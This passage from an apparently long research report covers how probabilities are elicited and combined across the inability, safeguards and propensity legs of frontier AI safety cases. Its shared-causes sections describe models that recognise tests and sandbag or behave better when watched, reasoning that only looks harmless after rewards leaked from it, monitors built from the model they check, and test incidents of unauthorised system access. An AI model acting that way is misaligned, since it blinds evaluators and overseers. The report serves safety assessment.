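Another approach is to avoid judging dependence. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) write in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* that assessors can often say something useful about each channel separately but usually can't say anything about dependence. Their approach requires a system in which one channel is so simple that an assessor can believe it may contain no faults. If that channel has at most a 1% chance of containing a fault, and the other has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of at most 0.001, the system's pfd is at most 0.00001. If the assessor has a 5% doubt about each claim, the doubt about the result is at most 10%, however the two doubts are related.

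Littlewood and Povyakalo found only one data set on how large the doubt about two channels should be, from Knight and Leveson's experiment. In 139 of the 162 pairs of programs, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the pair was no worse than independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo took the other 23 pairs, or 14.2%, as an estimate of the doubt. The true share could be higher, because the test can miss pairs that are worse than independent, especially when failures are rare. They also note that the program was not comparable to a real protection system. By the table above, a doubt of 14.2% would support the claim after 100,000 demands without a failure, but not after 50,000.

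Real systems could provide better evidence. Several have run two or more channels for years, and records of one channel failing while another worked would show something about how their failures are related. Littlewood and Povyakalo knew of no system whose operators routinely recorded these events, and had seen no published data of this kind.

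## How have AI safety researchers elicited and combined judgments so far?

AI safety researchers have only recently begun to put probabilities on safety arguments. They have mostly assumed that the claims in an argument are independent, or used a formula that gives a cautious answer however dependent the claims are. A few studies have asked experts for conditional probabilities, but nobody seems to have asked how likely one leg of an AI safety case is to fail if another leg has failed.

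### Seven claims treated as independent

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, starting from a template for cyber misuse that Goemans and colleagues had published. They found that each of seven components needed about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. The template relies partly on monitoring after release, because nobody can test an AI model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet. If a new kind appears, the developer has to take the model offline quickly.

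Barrett and colleagues filled in this part of the argument with invented details, setting a seven-day limit and dividing it into three steps. The evidence for each step counts only if a side-claim is also true, for example that an emergency drill resembled a real one.

| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
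| The developer updates the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The steps follow one another without delay | | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All of them | | | 0.17 |

Multiplying is correct only if the seven numbers are independent. Barrett and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule, the sum of doubts, which adds up the seven doubts and subtracts the total from 1. The doubts here add up to 1.5, so the rule gives a confidence of 0. This rule does not assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. The total doubt cannot exceed the sum of the seven doubts, no matter how they overlap. If we know nothing about the dependence, confidence in the seven-day claim could be anything from 0 to 0.6, the smallest of the seven numbers.

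They acknowledge that the claims are probably related, because the same budget, staff and research may support all three steps. They also point out that the decision to take the model offline depends on what the monitoring finds. But they don't estimate the size of either effect.

Other methods have the same gap. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives each claim an "opinion", which records how much an assessor believes it, disbelieves it or is unsure, and combines these into an opinion on the top claim. It notes that real evidence often violates its independence assumption, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. It leaves a proper treatment of dependence to future work, and adds that larger arguments need more conditional judgments, which would require structured elicitation.

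### How surprising would the next test be?

Assurance 2.0 does include one formula that takes dependence into account. If *C* is a claim and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are two pieces of evidence for it, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}$$

The second piece of evidence adds a lot if it would be surprising given the first piece alone but unsurprising if the claim were also true.

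Suppose a reviewer has read a red team's report and is 80% confident that the coding agent can't carry out a billion-dollar attack. A second red team then reports that the agent failed its tests too. The reviewer thinks this result was 95% likely if the agent lacks the ability. The reviewer must also judge how likely the second team would be to miss the ability if the first team had missed it.

If the teams used different tasks and methods, the answer might be 20%. The overall probability of the second report was then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%, and confidence rises to (0.8 × 0.95) / 0.8 = 95%. If the second team reused the first team's tasks, the answer might be 85%. The probability of the report was then 93%, and confidence rises only to about 82%.

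That question is about dependence, and a reviewer can picture the situation it describes. Barrett and colleagues apply the idea to detecting new attacks by watching dark web chat groups and by sharing reports between companies' security teams. They say experts would have to judge how much these two methods overlap, but they didn't ask any experts to do so.

In the later trial case for an imaginary robotics company, Barrett and colleagues report that researchers weighed the evidence for a Google DeepMind inability argument by how far it should shift a reviewer's belief. The tests only weakly supported the stronger claims, such as that the AI lacks basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. Nobody has yet gathered the evidence for the case's controls, so it has not been weighed in this way.

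### A different rule for each kind of argument

The developers of Assurance 2.0 no longer recommend the two rules that Barrett and colleagues used, except in special cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that both rules give lower confidence at each level of an argument, so confidence in the top claim always ends up very low. The rules also ignore whether the claims in an argument are alternatives or links in a chain.

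Their new method starts from all the ways in which the top claim could be false, which they call concerns. Each supporting claim eliminates some of them. Confidence in the top claim is the share that the supporting claims eliminate between them:

$$\text{conf}(A \text{ and } B \text{ together}) = \text{conf}(A) + \text{conf}(B) - \text{overlap}$$

The assessor decides how the claims are related, and each kind of relationship has its own formula, so they rarely have to estimate the overlap as a number. The table shows the result of each formula for three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

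| Rule | How the claims are related | What the assessor must judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | They are different reasons for the same conclusion | Whether the doubts are independent | 0.997 |
| Containment | One claim eliminates every concern that the others do | Nothing more, since this is the worst case for diverse claims | 0.9 |
| Partition | Each covers its own part of the problem, such as one hazard | Whether the parts overlap or leave gaps, and how much each matters (here 50%, 30% and 20%) | 0.865 |
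| Cumulative | Each builds on the ones before | How likely each claim is if the earlier ones are true (here 0.89 and 0.95 for the later two) | 0.761 |
| Product | All must hold | Whether the claims are independent | 0.612 |
| Sum of doubts | All must hold | Nothing more, since this is the worst case for such claims | 0.55 |

With the same three confidences, the remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45% depending on the rule, a factor of 150. Choosing a rule is therefore a judgment about dependence, and it can matter far more than the confidences. Only the cumulative rule requires conditional probabilities.

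The inability, safeguards and propensity legs fit the diversity rule, which multiplies the doubts about each leg. Bloomfield and Rushby still want reviewers to accept every leg as sound before they calculate anything, so that a sound leg can't make up for an unsound one. If an assessor can't tell how the legs are related, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several rules and looking more closely if the results differ much. For two legs, the diversity rule gives the figure worked out earlier for independent legs, and the containment rule gives the worst-case figure.

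One of their examples handles doubt about diversity in a questionable way. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. But the assessor is only 90% confident in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse enough, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.6%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which would mean that adding static analysis weakened the case.

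Multiplying by 0.9 treats the whole case as worthless if the side-claim is false. If the methods turn out not to be diverse, though, the assessor still has the testing. Using the containment rule for that possibility gives

$$0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.9905$$

The remaining doubt is about 1%, not 10%. Littlewood and Povyakalo's bound for two software channels also gives about 1% if the assessor's doubts are 5% and 10%, with a 10% doubt about independence. The lower figure makes sense only if a false side-claim would undermine both methods, so the assessor needs to say which kind of failure they mean.

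### Reworking the seven-day claim

Bloomfield and Rushby also return to Barrett and colleagues' example and classify its three steps as cumulative, because the developer can update the safety case only after detecting an attack. Before accounting for the side-claim about delays, the calculation is still 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.22. They argue that this product is now exact, because each step's definition already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

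This is right if the assessor made the same assumption when choosing the numbers. Suppose instead that the assessor thought about each step separately, and that the developer's safety team has an even chance of being well staffed. The table gives invented probabilities that average to the original three.

| Step | Well staffed | Poorly staffed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
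| Update the safety case | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Take the model offline | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| All three | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The chance that all three steps succeed rises from 22% to 28%. If detection succeeds, the chance of a timely update rises from 81% to 87%, and if both succeed, the chance of taking the model offline rises from 56% to 67%. An assessor who gives 81% and 56% could mean the chance of each step on its own or its chance given that the earlier steps succeeded, and a reader can't tell which unless the assessor wrote down the question they were answering.

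For more complicated links, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. In their example, engineers write a program from a specification, and also derive from it the standard for judging whether each test run passed. A wrong specification can therefore spoil both. They give these probabilities:

- The specification is wrong with probability 1%.
- The program is wrong with probability 1% if the specification is right, and 50% if it is wrong.
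- The test standard is bad with probability 5% if the specification is right, and 98% if it is wrong.
- A wrong program passes the tests with probability 5% under a good standard, and 30% under a bad one.

With these numbers, a wrong program passes the tests about 14% of the time. If we ignored the shared specification and treated the test standard as independent of the program, we would get 6.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby print 33%, but with these inputs the chance can't exceed 30%. They say they made up the inputs and that the main benefit of such a model is to show which links matter.

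Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods. Only one had a positive view, having used Bayesian networks and found that experts could usefully judge the probabilities required.

### Attacks that need every step to succeed

Researchers have come closer to eliciting dependence in models of cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate how much AI adds to the harm that criminals and governments do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

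They asked human experts about only one kind, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal a company's files and demand payment. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited took part. The experts followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each question, each expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two limits. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and answered again.

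For each question, the researchers asked experts to assume that criminals had an AI model of a certain skill level, described by the hardest task it could solve in a test of hacking ability. With ten risk factors and five skill levels, each expert made 50 estimates per round, in a process that takes weeks or months. Asking about every pair of factors at every skill level would have added 225 estimates per round.

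Murray and colleagues instead asked how likely each step of the attack was to succeed if the previous step had succeeded. They argue that this is enough because the attack needs every step. That is true if a step can succeed only after all the earlier ones have, but they also say that the model's steps need not follow the order of the attack.

Suppose half of the criminal groups are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the others succeed with probability 0.1. A randomly chosen group then completes a ten-step attack about 17% of the time. An expert who answered every question correctly would say 50% for the first step and 82% for each of the other nine, which multiply to only 8%. The result is too low because a group that has succeeded at eight steps is almost certainly skilled, but each question mentions only one earlier step. Assuming that the steps are independent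 would give a much worse estimate of 0.1%. In practice, an expert might imagine that all the earlier steps had succeeded, and their answers would then give the right result.

The experts didn't judge how the four main factors are related. Murray and colleagues say that more groups would probably attack if attacks were more likely to succeed, but they didn't measure this. They considered copulas but decided against them for simplicity. When several steps share a cause, such as the attackers' skill, they suggest adding that cause to the model as its own variable.

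Disagreement between experts does introduce some dependence between the factors, because the simulation takes all the factors from one expert at a time. Suppose one expert expects 300 attacks a year with a 3% chance of success each, and another expects 100 with a 1% chance. They forecast 9 and 1 successful attacks, an average of 5. Averaging each factor across the experts first would give 200 attacks with a 2% chance, or 4 successful attacks.

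Murray and colleagues identify a larger problem that their models leave out. Every estimate relies on tests of what the AI can do, so if the testers didn't get the AI's best performance, or the AI deliberately did badly, all the estimates would be too low at once. They call this "a massive common cause" and expect it to outweigh every number in the models.

Their checks of the experts' answers gave mixed results. If everyone has the same information, experts further from the group's average should usually give wider ranges, but the rank correlation between distance and width averaged only 0.38 across the nine experts, varying from 0.08 to 0.8. The researchers also replaced three of the 12 baseline probabilities they sent to one reviewer with false values, and the reviewer objected to all three. That is encouraging for single probabilities, but nobody ran the same test with a false judgment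 of dependence.

### Conditional forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed larger groups. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, it recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The institute also asked about the effect of safeguards.

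This is a conditional probability, and it shows how much an inability argument matters. If that argument is wrong in the way the question describes, the risk is five times as high. But the question is about the harm itself, so to get the dependence between two legs, the institute would have had to ask how much more likely the safeguards are to fail if AI models turn out to have these abilities.

Conditional forecasts can also be used to check whether one expert's answers are coherent. If an expert's 0.3% is an overall forecast, it must be a weighted average of the risk with and without the new abilities. If the expert puts the risk with the abilities at 1.5%, they can't coherently think the abilities are more than 20% likely, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. The check doesn't work for medians, since the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

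In one case, the Forecasting Research Institute could score some of its forecasts. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much AI models help people with laboratory work, and forecasters predicted the results, so the trial served as a seed question. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting events, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology.

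The forecasters also said that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The trial can't be used to score that answer, because it doesn't measure how laboratory skill affects the risk of an outbreak. After the forecasters saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the outbreak risk moved much closer together. Some of this convergence was probably a sensible response to the same new evidence, and some may have been imitation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it separately.

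### Verdicts on whole arguments

Outside reviewers have also judged real risk reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's later review of the case on misalignment compared the arguments in more detail, giving more weight to the models' limited capabilities than to safeguards or alignment training. A safeguards argument might deserve little weight because the safeguards are weak in themselves, or because they look strong but are likely to fail in the same circumstances as the inability argument. The ranking is useful, but it doesn't separate these two reasons.

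Suppose the inability leg has a 5% chance of failing. If the safeguards leg has a 50% chance of failing whether or not the inability leg fails, there is a 2.5% chance that both fail. That chance is also 2.5% if the safeguards leg has only a 5% chance of failing overall, but a 50% chance when the inability leg has failed. In the first case, the developer should build better safeguards. In the second, it should look for the shared cause, such as a weak red team, because fixing that would improve both legs.

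### Language models as experts

Human experts are scarce and take months to answer, so two of the research groups also tried language models. Barrett and colleagues ran a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each told to play one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. The panel stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points.

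As a test, the panel forecast 100 yes/no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that were posted after the model's training data ended and whose answers were known by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, even though the humans could use more recent information. Its probabilities were also less extreme, which can improve calibration without any skill at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

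The panel's final answer gives more weight to copies that changed their estimates least from round to round, whereas Cooke's classical model weights experts by how accurate their earlier answers proved to be.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight doubts that the cyber template lists. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including that serious attacks may stay secret (69%), that developers have reasons not to shut a model down (67%), and that evaluators under pressure may choose biased tasks (66%). It put the eighth, that a model might scheme to resist the further training that testers use to bring out its abilities, at 19%. Ten repeats of the whole procedure gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points, which shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that it is accurate.

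The panel judged each doubt separately. The chance that none of the eight is justified is about 0.03% if the doubts are independent and 27% if they overlap as much as possible. Some overlap seems likely, since commercial pressure could both bias the evaluators and discourage a shutdown. Barrett and colleagues expect that more work on the safety case would remove or reduce most of the doubts, but their method for deciding which to investigate first also assumes the doubts are independent.

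Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five detailed descriptions of cybersecurity experts to imitate, and compared its estimates with people's answers to the same questions. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

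These differences compound when the model multiplies the factors. If a simulated expert's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half the human experts', the total risk is an eighth as large. For some skill levels, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'. No one knows which estimate was closer to the truth. The researchers used simulated experts for the other eight kinds of attack, so those results may be too low for the same reason.

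The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the descriptions of the simulated experts may have been too similar. Fifty copies of one model, or five characters it plays, come from the same training data and probably share many mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.

Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so newer models may make smaller errors. Language models can also answer thousands of questions quickly, including the 225 about pairs of factors that would exhaust a human panel. But their answers may not be coherent. In these questions, an AI that can solve a harder task can also solve all the easier ones, so its contribution to an attack should never fall as the tasks it can solve get harder, but the simulated experts sometimes said it did. Neither group tested its models on judgments of dependence.

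## What would reviewers be asked about the legs of a frontier AI safety case?

Nobody seems to have asked the reviewers of an AI safety case how likely its legs are to fail together, so anyone who wants to ask has to assemble a procedure from methods that analysts use elsewhere. One version would have eight steps:

1. Define the failure of each leg as an event that someone could check.
2. Ask each reviewer, separately, how likely each leg is to fail.
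3. List the causes that could make more than one leg fail.
4. For each cause, ask how likely it is, and how likely each leg is to fail with it and without it.
5. Calculate the joint probability from those answers.
6. Ask directly how likely the safeguards leg is to fail if the inability leg has failed.
7. If the direct answer and the calculated one disagree, help the reviewer find out why.
8. Report a range.

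Reviewers should answer step 6 before they see the result of step 5, because otherwise many would repeat it. Steps 3 and 4 matter most, because people tend to overlook shared evidence until someone points it out, and reviewers can think about a weak red team more easily than about a correlation.

### What counts as failure

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a claim as a true/false statement about a property of a particular object. "The coding agent can't carry out a billion-dollar attack" fits that definition, but the only sure way to find it false is to suffer the attack. Reviewers therefore need a stand-in event with a deadline and a budget. For the coding agent, the definitions might be:

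- The inability leg fails if, within a year of release, an outside team with $1 million gets the agent to complete a full simulated attack.
- The safeguards leg fails if, in the same year and with the same budget, an outside team gets the released agent through the main steps of an attack before any monitor raises an alarm.
- The propensity leg fails if, in the same year, the agent breaks into a system that nobody asked it to enter.

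These events are probably more likely than the failures they stand for, since one break-in falls far short of a billion dollars of damage. The joint probability of these events is therefore not the probability of a catastrophe, but it shows how far the legs overlap.

Whether a leg has failed can depend on how the question defines failure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition of that report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An inability leg would therefore have held if failure meant a high risk of catastrophe, but might have failed if it meant crossing the threshold.

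Some cases are hard to classify even with a careful definition. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Reviewers should decide in advance whether an incident like these counts as a failure of the propensity leg, because afterwards the developer and its critics will have reasons to give different answers.

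Developers have not always made their claims this definite. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, noted a lack of falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. It also noted that Anthropic never said how much misaligned behaviour would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals.

Once the events are fixed, each reviewer gives the lowest and highest plausible probabilities and a best guess for each leg. Reviewers who won't state a probability could pick from a scale of levels, as nuclear analysts do. Suppose the best guess for every leg is 0.05.

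### Causes that could defeat several legs

To find shared causes, the analyst can adapt a question that Barrett and colleagues recommend to safety case teams: "If our safety case failed, what would be the most likely reason why?" The analyst would ask reviewers to suppose that two legs had failed and to give the most likely reason. Barrett and colleagues also want challengers inside and outside the company to look for flaws, because the people who wrote the case are motivated to find it convincing. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests four causes that any list should include.

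The model may recognise when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each developer's closed models, the newest scored highest. Li and colleagues note that a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would distort evidence for a propensity leg, or deliberately underperform, which would distort evidence for an inability leg.

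It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) describes safety tests of models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. This gap might arise because an obvious hazard both reveals a test and makes refusal more likely. The researchers found no sign that suspecting a test systematically influenced the outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the right response to a test might be to refuse, then poured the hazardous liquid anyway.

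*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists similarly mixed findings. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research found that training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so the models may have improved partly because they recognised tests.

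The analyst should list "the agent behaves more dangerously in real use than in tests because it can tell them apart" as the cause for reviewers to consider. Asking how the legs would do if the agent could not recognise tests is not much use, because it is close to certain that the best models can.

A second cause is weak elicitation, meaning that testers get much less out of the model than a determined attacker would. Anthropic argued that limits on Opus 4.6's ability to hide its reasoning, together with the monitors, made ambitious harmful actions very difficult. METR objected that the evidence for those limits did not come from strong elicitation methods such as further training. If the tests understated this ability, the argument about monitoring would weaken too.

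Good tests of the strongest models are also running out. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. When METR (2026) ran a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

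Several legs may also depend on the same team or tools. One evaluation partner built all the tests in which the four Claude incidents happened. A fault in shared tests can distort more than one kind of evidence. For example, internet access may help a model solve tasks it couldn't have solved alone, and the model's break-ins are hard to interpret if its instructions described them as simulated. Anthropic's first search for such incidents, through about 141,000 transcripts, also missed a set in which models had internet access.

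An error in training can have a similar effect. According to a news item on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic disclosed that the written reasoning of two models had leaked into the calculation of their training rewards in an estimated 2.7% or more of episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. That would weaken both the monitors that read the reasoning and the evidence that the model has no harmful aims.

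Lastly, a developer may build its monitors and graders from the model they are supposed to check, or from a closely related one. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6, acting as a monitor, would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. It saw nothing concerning, but relied largely on automatic grading by the previous version, Opus 4.5. METR also expected that models could recognise such scenarios as artificial, so two of the causes on this list could have affected the same test.

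In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer. They agreed more often if they shared a developer or an architecture, or if both were accurate overall. When two related models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

Choosing a monitor from another company may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes/no questions, and the correlations between their errors range from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation is unavoidable because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome. A surprising outcome therefore makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned separately.

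A safety case can also create a shared cause of failure by making several claims depend on one. Anthropic's August 2026 report makes eight main claims about misalignment, and the first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round the company's oversight undetected. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that many later claims treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence of safety, which works only if the first claim is true. Among the limitations of its assessment, Anthropic lists the possibilities that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that they recognise tests more widely.

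### Failure modes that alignment methods share

Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* is the closest thing to a published list of shared causes. They took seven techniques for making AI systems safe and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people rate highly.
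- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from another AI system.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a more capable model on the judgments of a weaker supervisor.

Dung and Mai conclude that the same five conditions could defeat all three. AI abilities might become very advanced or jump suddenly. A model might learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Further training on a narrow task might bring out broad misbehaviour. Judging an answer might be about as hard as producing it. Good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems.

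Other combinations overlap less. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers read or change a model's internal activity. In Dung and Mai's detailed analysis, these two share only one clear failure mode, which is that good behaviour in training may not carry over. In theory, that makes them a better pair than RLHF and RLAIF, but when Dung and Mai wrote, nobody had yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

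They call the analysis highly exploratory, and it has no probabilities. It also leaves out testing and monitoring, on which the inability and safeguards legs depend. It is most relevant to the propensity leg, because a developer that cites RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training as three reasons to trust its model may have little more than one. Reviewers could also borrow the format and fill in a grid for the legs:

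| Shared cause | Inability leg | Safeguards leg | Propensity leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Testers miss the ability | Testers miss ways past the filters and monitors | Testers miss situations that trigger bad behaviour |
| The agent acts differently in tests | It underperforms | It holds back when it plays the attacker | It behaves well |
| Faulty test software | Successful attacks score as failures | Breaches go unrecorded | Logs leave out bad behaviour |
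| Monitor or grader from the same model | The grader misjudges the agent's work | The monitor shares the agent's blind spots | The grader overlooks the behaviour |

### Three legs and one cause

The next table shows how one reviewer might answer if weak elicitation were the only shared cause. The numbers are invented, and the last column is the average of the other two, weighted by 0.05 and 0.95.

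| | If elicitation was weak (probability 0.05) | If it was not (probability 0.95) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability leg fails | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Safeguards leg fails | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Propensity leg fails | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Inability and safeguards legs both fail | 0.267 | 0.0006 | 0.0139 |
| All three fail | 0.064 | 0.000024 | 0.0032 |

Each leg's overall failure probability matches the 0.05 that the reviewer gave at the start, but this won't always happen. If the reviewer had given weak elicitation a probability of 0.10, it alone would give the inability leg a 0.062 probability of failing. That contradicts the original 0.05, so the analyst would ask the reviewer which number to change.

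As in the earlier shared-cause model, the calculation assumes that nothing else links the legs. For all three,

$$0.05 \times 0.62 \times 0.43 \times 0.24 + 0.95 \times 0.02 \times 0.03 \times 0.04 \approx 0.0032$$

The inability and safeguards legs have a phi of only 0.24, but they are 5.6 times as likely to fail together as the 0.0025 expected under independence. The probability that all three legs fail together is 0.0032, about 26 times the 0.000125 expected under independence.

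The propensity leg also fails one time in 20 on its own, but it cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about four rather than 20, from 0.0139 to 0.0032. When the other two legs have both failed, there is a 96% chance that elicitation was weak, and the propensity leg fails 24% of the time when elicitation is weak.

A second cause requires more questions but the same kind of arithmetic. Suppose there is also a 3% chance that the agent acts more dangerously outside tests, and that this alone would make the legs fail with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. If the two causes are independent and the analyst combines them with the noisy-OR rule, the chance that all three legs fail rises from 0.0032 to 0.0045. Both causes would be present only 0.15% of the time, but those cases account for about 9% of the 0.0045.

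### Comparing the result with a direct answer

With weak elicitation as the only cause, the safeguards leg has a 0.0139/0.05 = 28% chance of failing if the inability leg has failed. Suppose the reviewer's direct answer to that question was 15%. The analyst can trace the disagreement to one number. By the reviewer's own figures, if the inability leg has failed, the chance that elicitation was weak is 0.05 × 0.62 / 0.05 = 62%, and so

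$$P(B \mid A) = 0.62 \times 0.43 + 0.38 \times 0.03 \approx 0.28$$

To get 15%, that chance would have to be 30%. The analyst might therefore ask, "Your answers imply that if the inability leg is wrong, weak elicitation is the reason about six times in ten. Does that sound right?" A reviewer who had not worked backwards from the failure to its cause may accept the 28%.

If the reviewer thinks six in ten is too high, they have to change an earlier answer. Lowering the probability of weak elicitation from 5% to 1.4% would produce the 15%, but it would also reduce the inability leg's own chance of failure to 2.8%. The reviewer would then have to accept that figure or raise another number.

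There is little evidence about which of the two answers is more reliable. The floating-rock experiment supports judging causes one at a time, but its participants first practised by trial and error, which reviewers of a safety case can't do. If the reviewer can't reconcile the answers, the analyst should report both.

### Which answers matter most

The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others fixed, so the legs' overall failure probabilities can change too.

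| Change | Inability and safeguards legs both fail | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0139 | 0.0032 |
| Weak elicitation has a probability of 0.10 | 0.0272 | 0.0064 |
| Weak elicitation has a probability of 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0007 |
| Propensity leg fails with 0.48, not 0.24, if elicitation was weak | 0.0139 | 0.0064 |
| Inability leg fails with 0.04, not 0.02, if elicitation was not weak | 0.0145 | 0.0032 |

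Almost all of the three-leg risk comes from the first product in the formula, so doubling the probability of weak elicitation roughly doubles the risk, as does doubling one leg's chance of failing when elicitation is weak. The legs' chances of failing when elicitation is not weak hardly matter. If the reviewer doubled all three of those, the legs' overall failure probabilities would rise to 6.9%, 7.9% and 8.8%, but the three-leg risk would rise by only about 5%. A reader who multiplied the overall probabilities would wrongly conclude that it had nearly quadrupled.

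Of the inputs that matter, the probability of the cause is probably the most useful to investigate, because it affects every leg and a developer can test it. Suppose the developer hires a second red team with far more time, which would have an 80% chance of exposing weak elicitation if the elicitation was weak. If this team finds nothing new, the probability of weak elicitation falls from 5% to about 1%, and the chance that all three legs fail falls to about 0.0007.

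The calculation also assumes that elicitation is either weak or not, although the weakness can be mild or severe. Suppose the two are equally likely. If the weakness is severe, the legs fail with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and if it is mild, with 0.34, 0.16 and 0.08. These average to the reviewer's 0.62, 0.43 and 0.24, but the chance that all three legs fail doubles to 0.0064. This is because the legs now tend to fail together even when elicitation is known to be weak, whereas the simple version assumed that they would then fail independently. Asking about mild and severe versions of the most important cause takes four more answers and removes most of this error.

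### Causes nobody listed

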